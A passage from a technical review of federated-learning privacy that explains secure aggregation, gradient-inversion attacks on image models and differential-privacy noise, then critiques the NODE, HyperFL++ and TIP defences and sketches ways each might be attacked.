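Secure aggregation leaves the gradients accurate but lets the server see only their sum. In the simplest version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its gradient entry and the other subtracts it. If the true entries are 5 and −12 and the secret number is 57, the server receives 62 and −69. The server can learn nothing useful from either number alone, but they add up to the correct total of −7. Real protocols do this with integers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a masked value looks completely random.

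Zhu and colleagues call cryptography the most secure of the defences they discuss, but object that secure aggregation needs gradients to be integers and so doesn't suit most convolutional networks. This objection is weak, because clients can multiply their gradients by a large fixed number and round, and with enough digits the rounding hardly matters. Zhu and colleagues also mention homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted gradients without decrypting them, and note that it protects only against the server. The real obstacles are that secure aggregation greatly complicates the system, according to Yue and colleagues, and that encryption adds heavy computation and communication, according to Ren and Zhang.

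The sum of the clients' gradients can still leak images. If each client takes one step from the same weights, the combined gradient equals the gradient of one large batch, which is harder for DLG to attack but not necessarily harder for other methods. The peeling attack recovered nearly all of 128 images from a single averaged gradient when the network began with a fully connected layer. Four clients with 32 images each would give it the same target, though it couldn't tell which client each image came from.

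A server can recover more images if it alters the model it sends to clients. *The Resource Problem of Using Linear Layer Leakage Attack in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that only attacks that add a specially built linear layer to the model keep recovering a large share of the images as the number of clients or the batch size grows. The attacker treats the summed update as separate client updates added together, not as one large update. The main limit is the extra memory and computation the layer needs, and an honest-but-curious server wouldn't add one.

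Secure aggregation also reduces the noise needed for differential privacy. If 100 clients must each hide their own gradient from the server, each adds noise with standard deviation $s$, and the noise in the sum has standard deviation $10s$. If the server sees only the sum, each client can add noise with standard deviation $s/10$, and the noise in the sum has standard deviation $s$. This works only if enough clients add their share.

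### Defences from 2026

Researchers are still looking for a defence that has smaller drawbacks than differential privacy and protects more reliably than pruning. The table shows how three defences proposed in 2026 performed on CIFAR-10 against the attack that worked best when no defence was used.

| Defence | Attacks tested | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NODE | DLG, iDLG, Geiping and colleagues' attack, CI-Net, DGGI | SSIM 0.99 (CI-Net) | SSIM 0.08 |
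| HyperFL++ | Geiping and colleagues' attack | 16.2 dB | 8.3 dB |
| TIP | Geiping and colleagues' attack, GIFD | 20.4 dB (GIFD) | 11.2 dB |

All of these are existing attacks, and none makes any allowance for the defence it faces.

**NODE**, by Ren and Zhang, adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient and scales it to the gradient's length:

$$\tilde g=g+\lVert g\rVert\tan\theta\;n,\qquad n\perp g,\quad\lVert n\rVert=1$$

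The cosine between $\tilde g$ and $g$ is then always $\cos\theta$. At the recommended $\cos\theta = 0.1$, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient, yet accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 89.3%. The noise shrinks with the gradient, so it doesn't overwhelm small gradients late in training, as DP-SGD's fixed-scale noise can.

This is the broadest test of the three, with five attacks, including a strong one. But an attacker who knows $\theta$ can recover the exact length of the true gradient by multiplying the length of $\tilde g$ by $\cos\theta$. This also undermines the theorem that NODE matches DP-SGD's privacy guarantee. Two datasets whose gradients differ in length never produce the same output, so an observer can tell them apart with certainty, which violates differential privacy.

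The noise may also be less of an obstacle than its length suggests. It spreads over about 11 million gradient entries in a ResNet-18, while changes to a CIFAR image can move the gradient in at most 3,072 independent directions near the private image. By a rough calculation, the part of the noise in those directions is about a sixth as long as the gradient. That part could still ruin the recovered image if it falls on image patterns that barely affect the gradient. Finding out whether it does ruin the image would require an attack built for NODE.

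In **HyperFL++**, by Guo, Huang and colleagues, each client shares only the weights of a hypernetwork, a second network that turns a list of 128 numbers into the weights of the client's image-processing layers. The client keeps that list and its classifier private. Accuracy was 71.8%, slightly higher than with ordinary federated averaging, probably because every client gets a personalised model.

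The privacy test used 50 images, one at a time. The paper argues that an adapted attack is infeasible because the server can't compute the dummy gradient without the private classifier. But an attacker could search for the classifier too, as DLG does with the label, and the paper doesn't test this. A plain hypernetwork might even make the attack easier. If its last layer has biases, their gradient after one local step is exactly the gradient of the image-processing weights. Dividing the layer's weight gradient by it gives the layer's input, which is enough to compute those weights. HyperFL++ compresses this layer, which blocks the simplest form of the calculation, but other forms might still work.

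*TIP* adds noise to the convolutional filters that matter most for classification and targets their high frequencies, on the theory that attackers need fine detail but classifiers don't. However, the frequency mask as printed excludes nothing for 3-by-3 filters, the main size in a ResNet-18, so the noise reaches every frequency. The test covered ten images per dataset. The noise level comes from a differential privacy formula with $\varepsilon=5$ per round. By simple addition, a client that joins 100 of the 1,000 rounds would reach a total $\varepsilon$ of 500, which is too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

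*TIP* gives no guarantee for a single round either, because it alters only a tenth of the channels in each convolutional layer and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker could use public images to estimate which channels the client altered, leave those out of the gradient distance and match the others, much as Balunović and colleagues did with Soteria.
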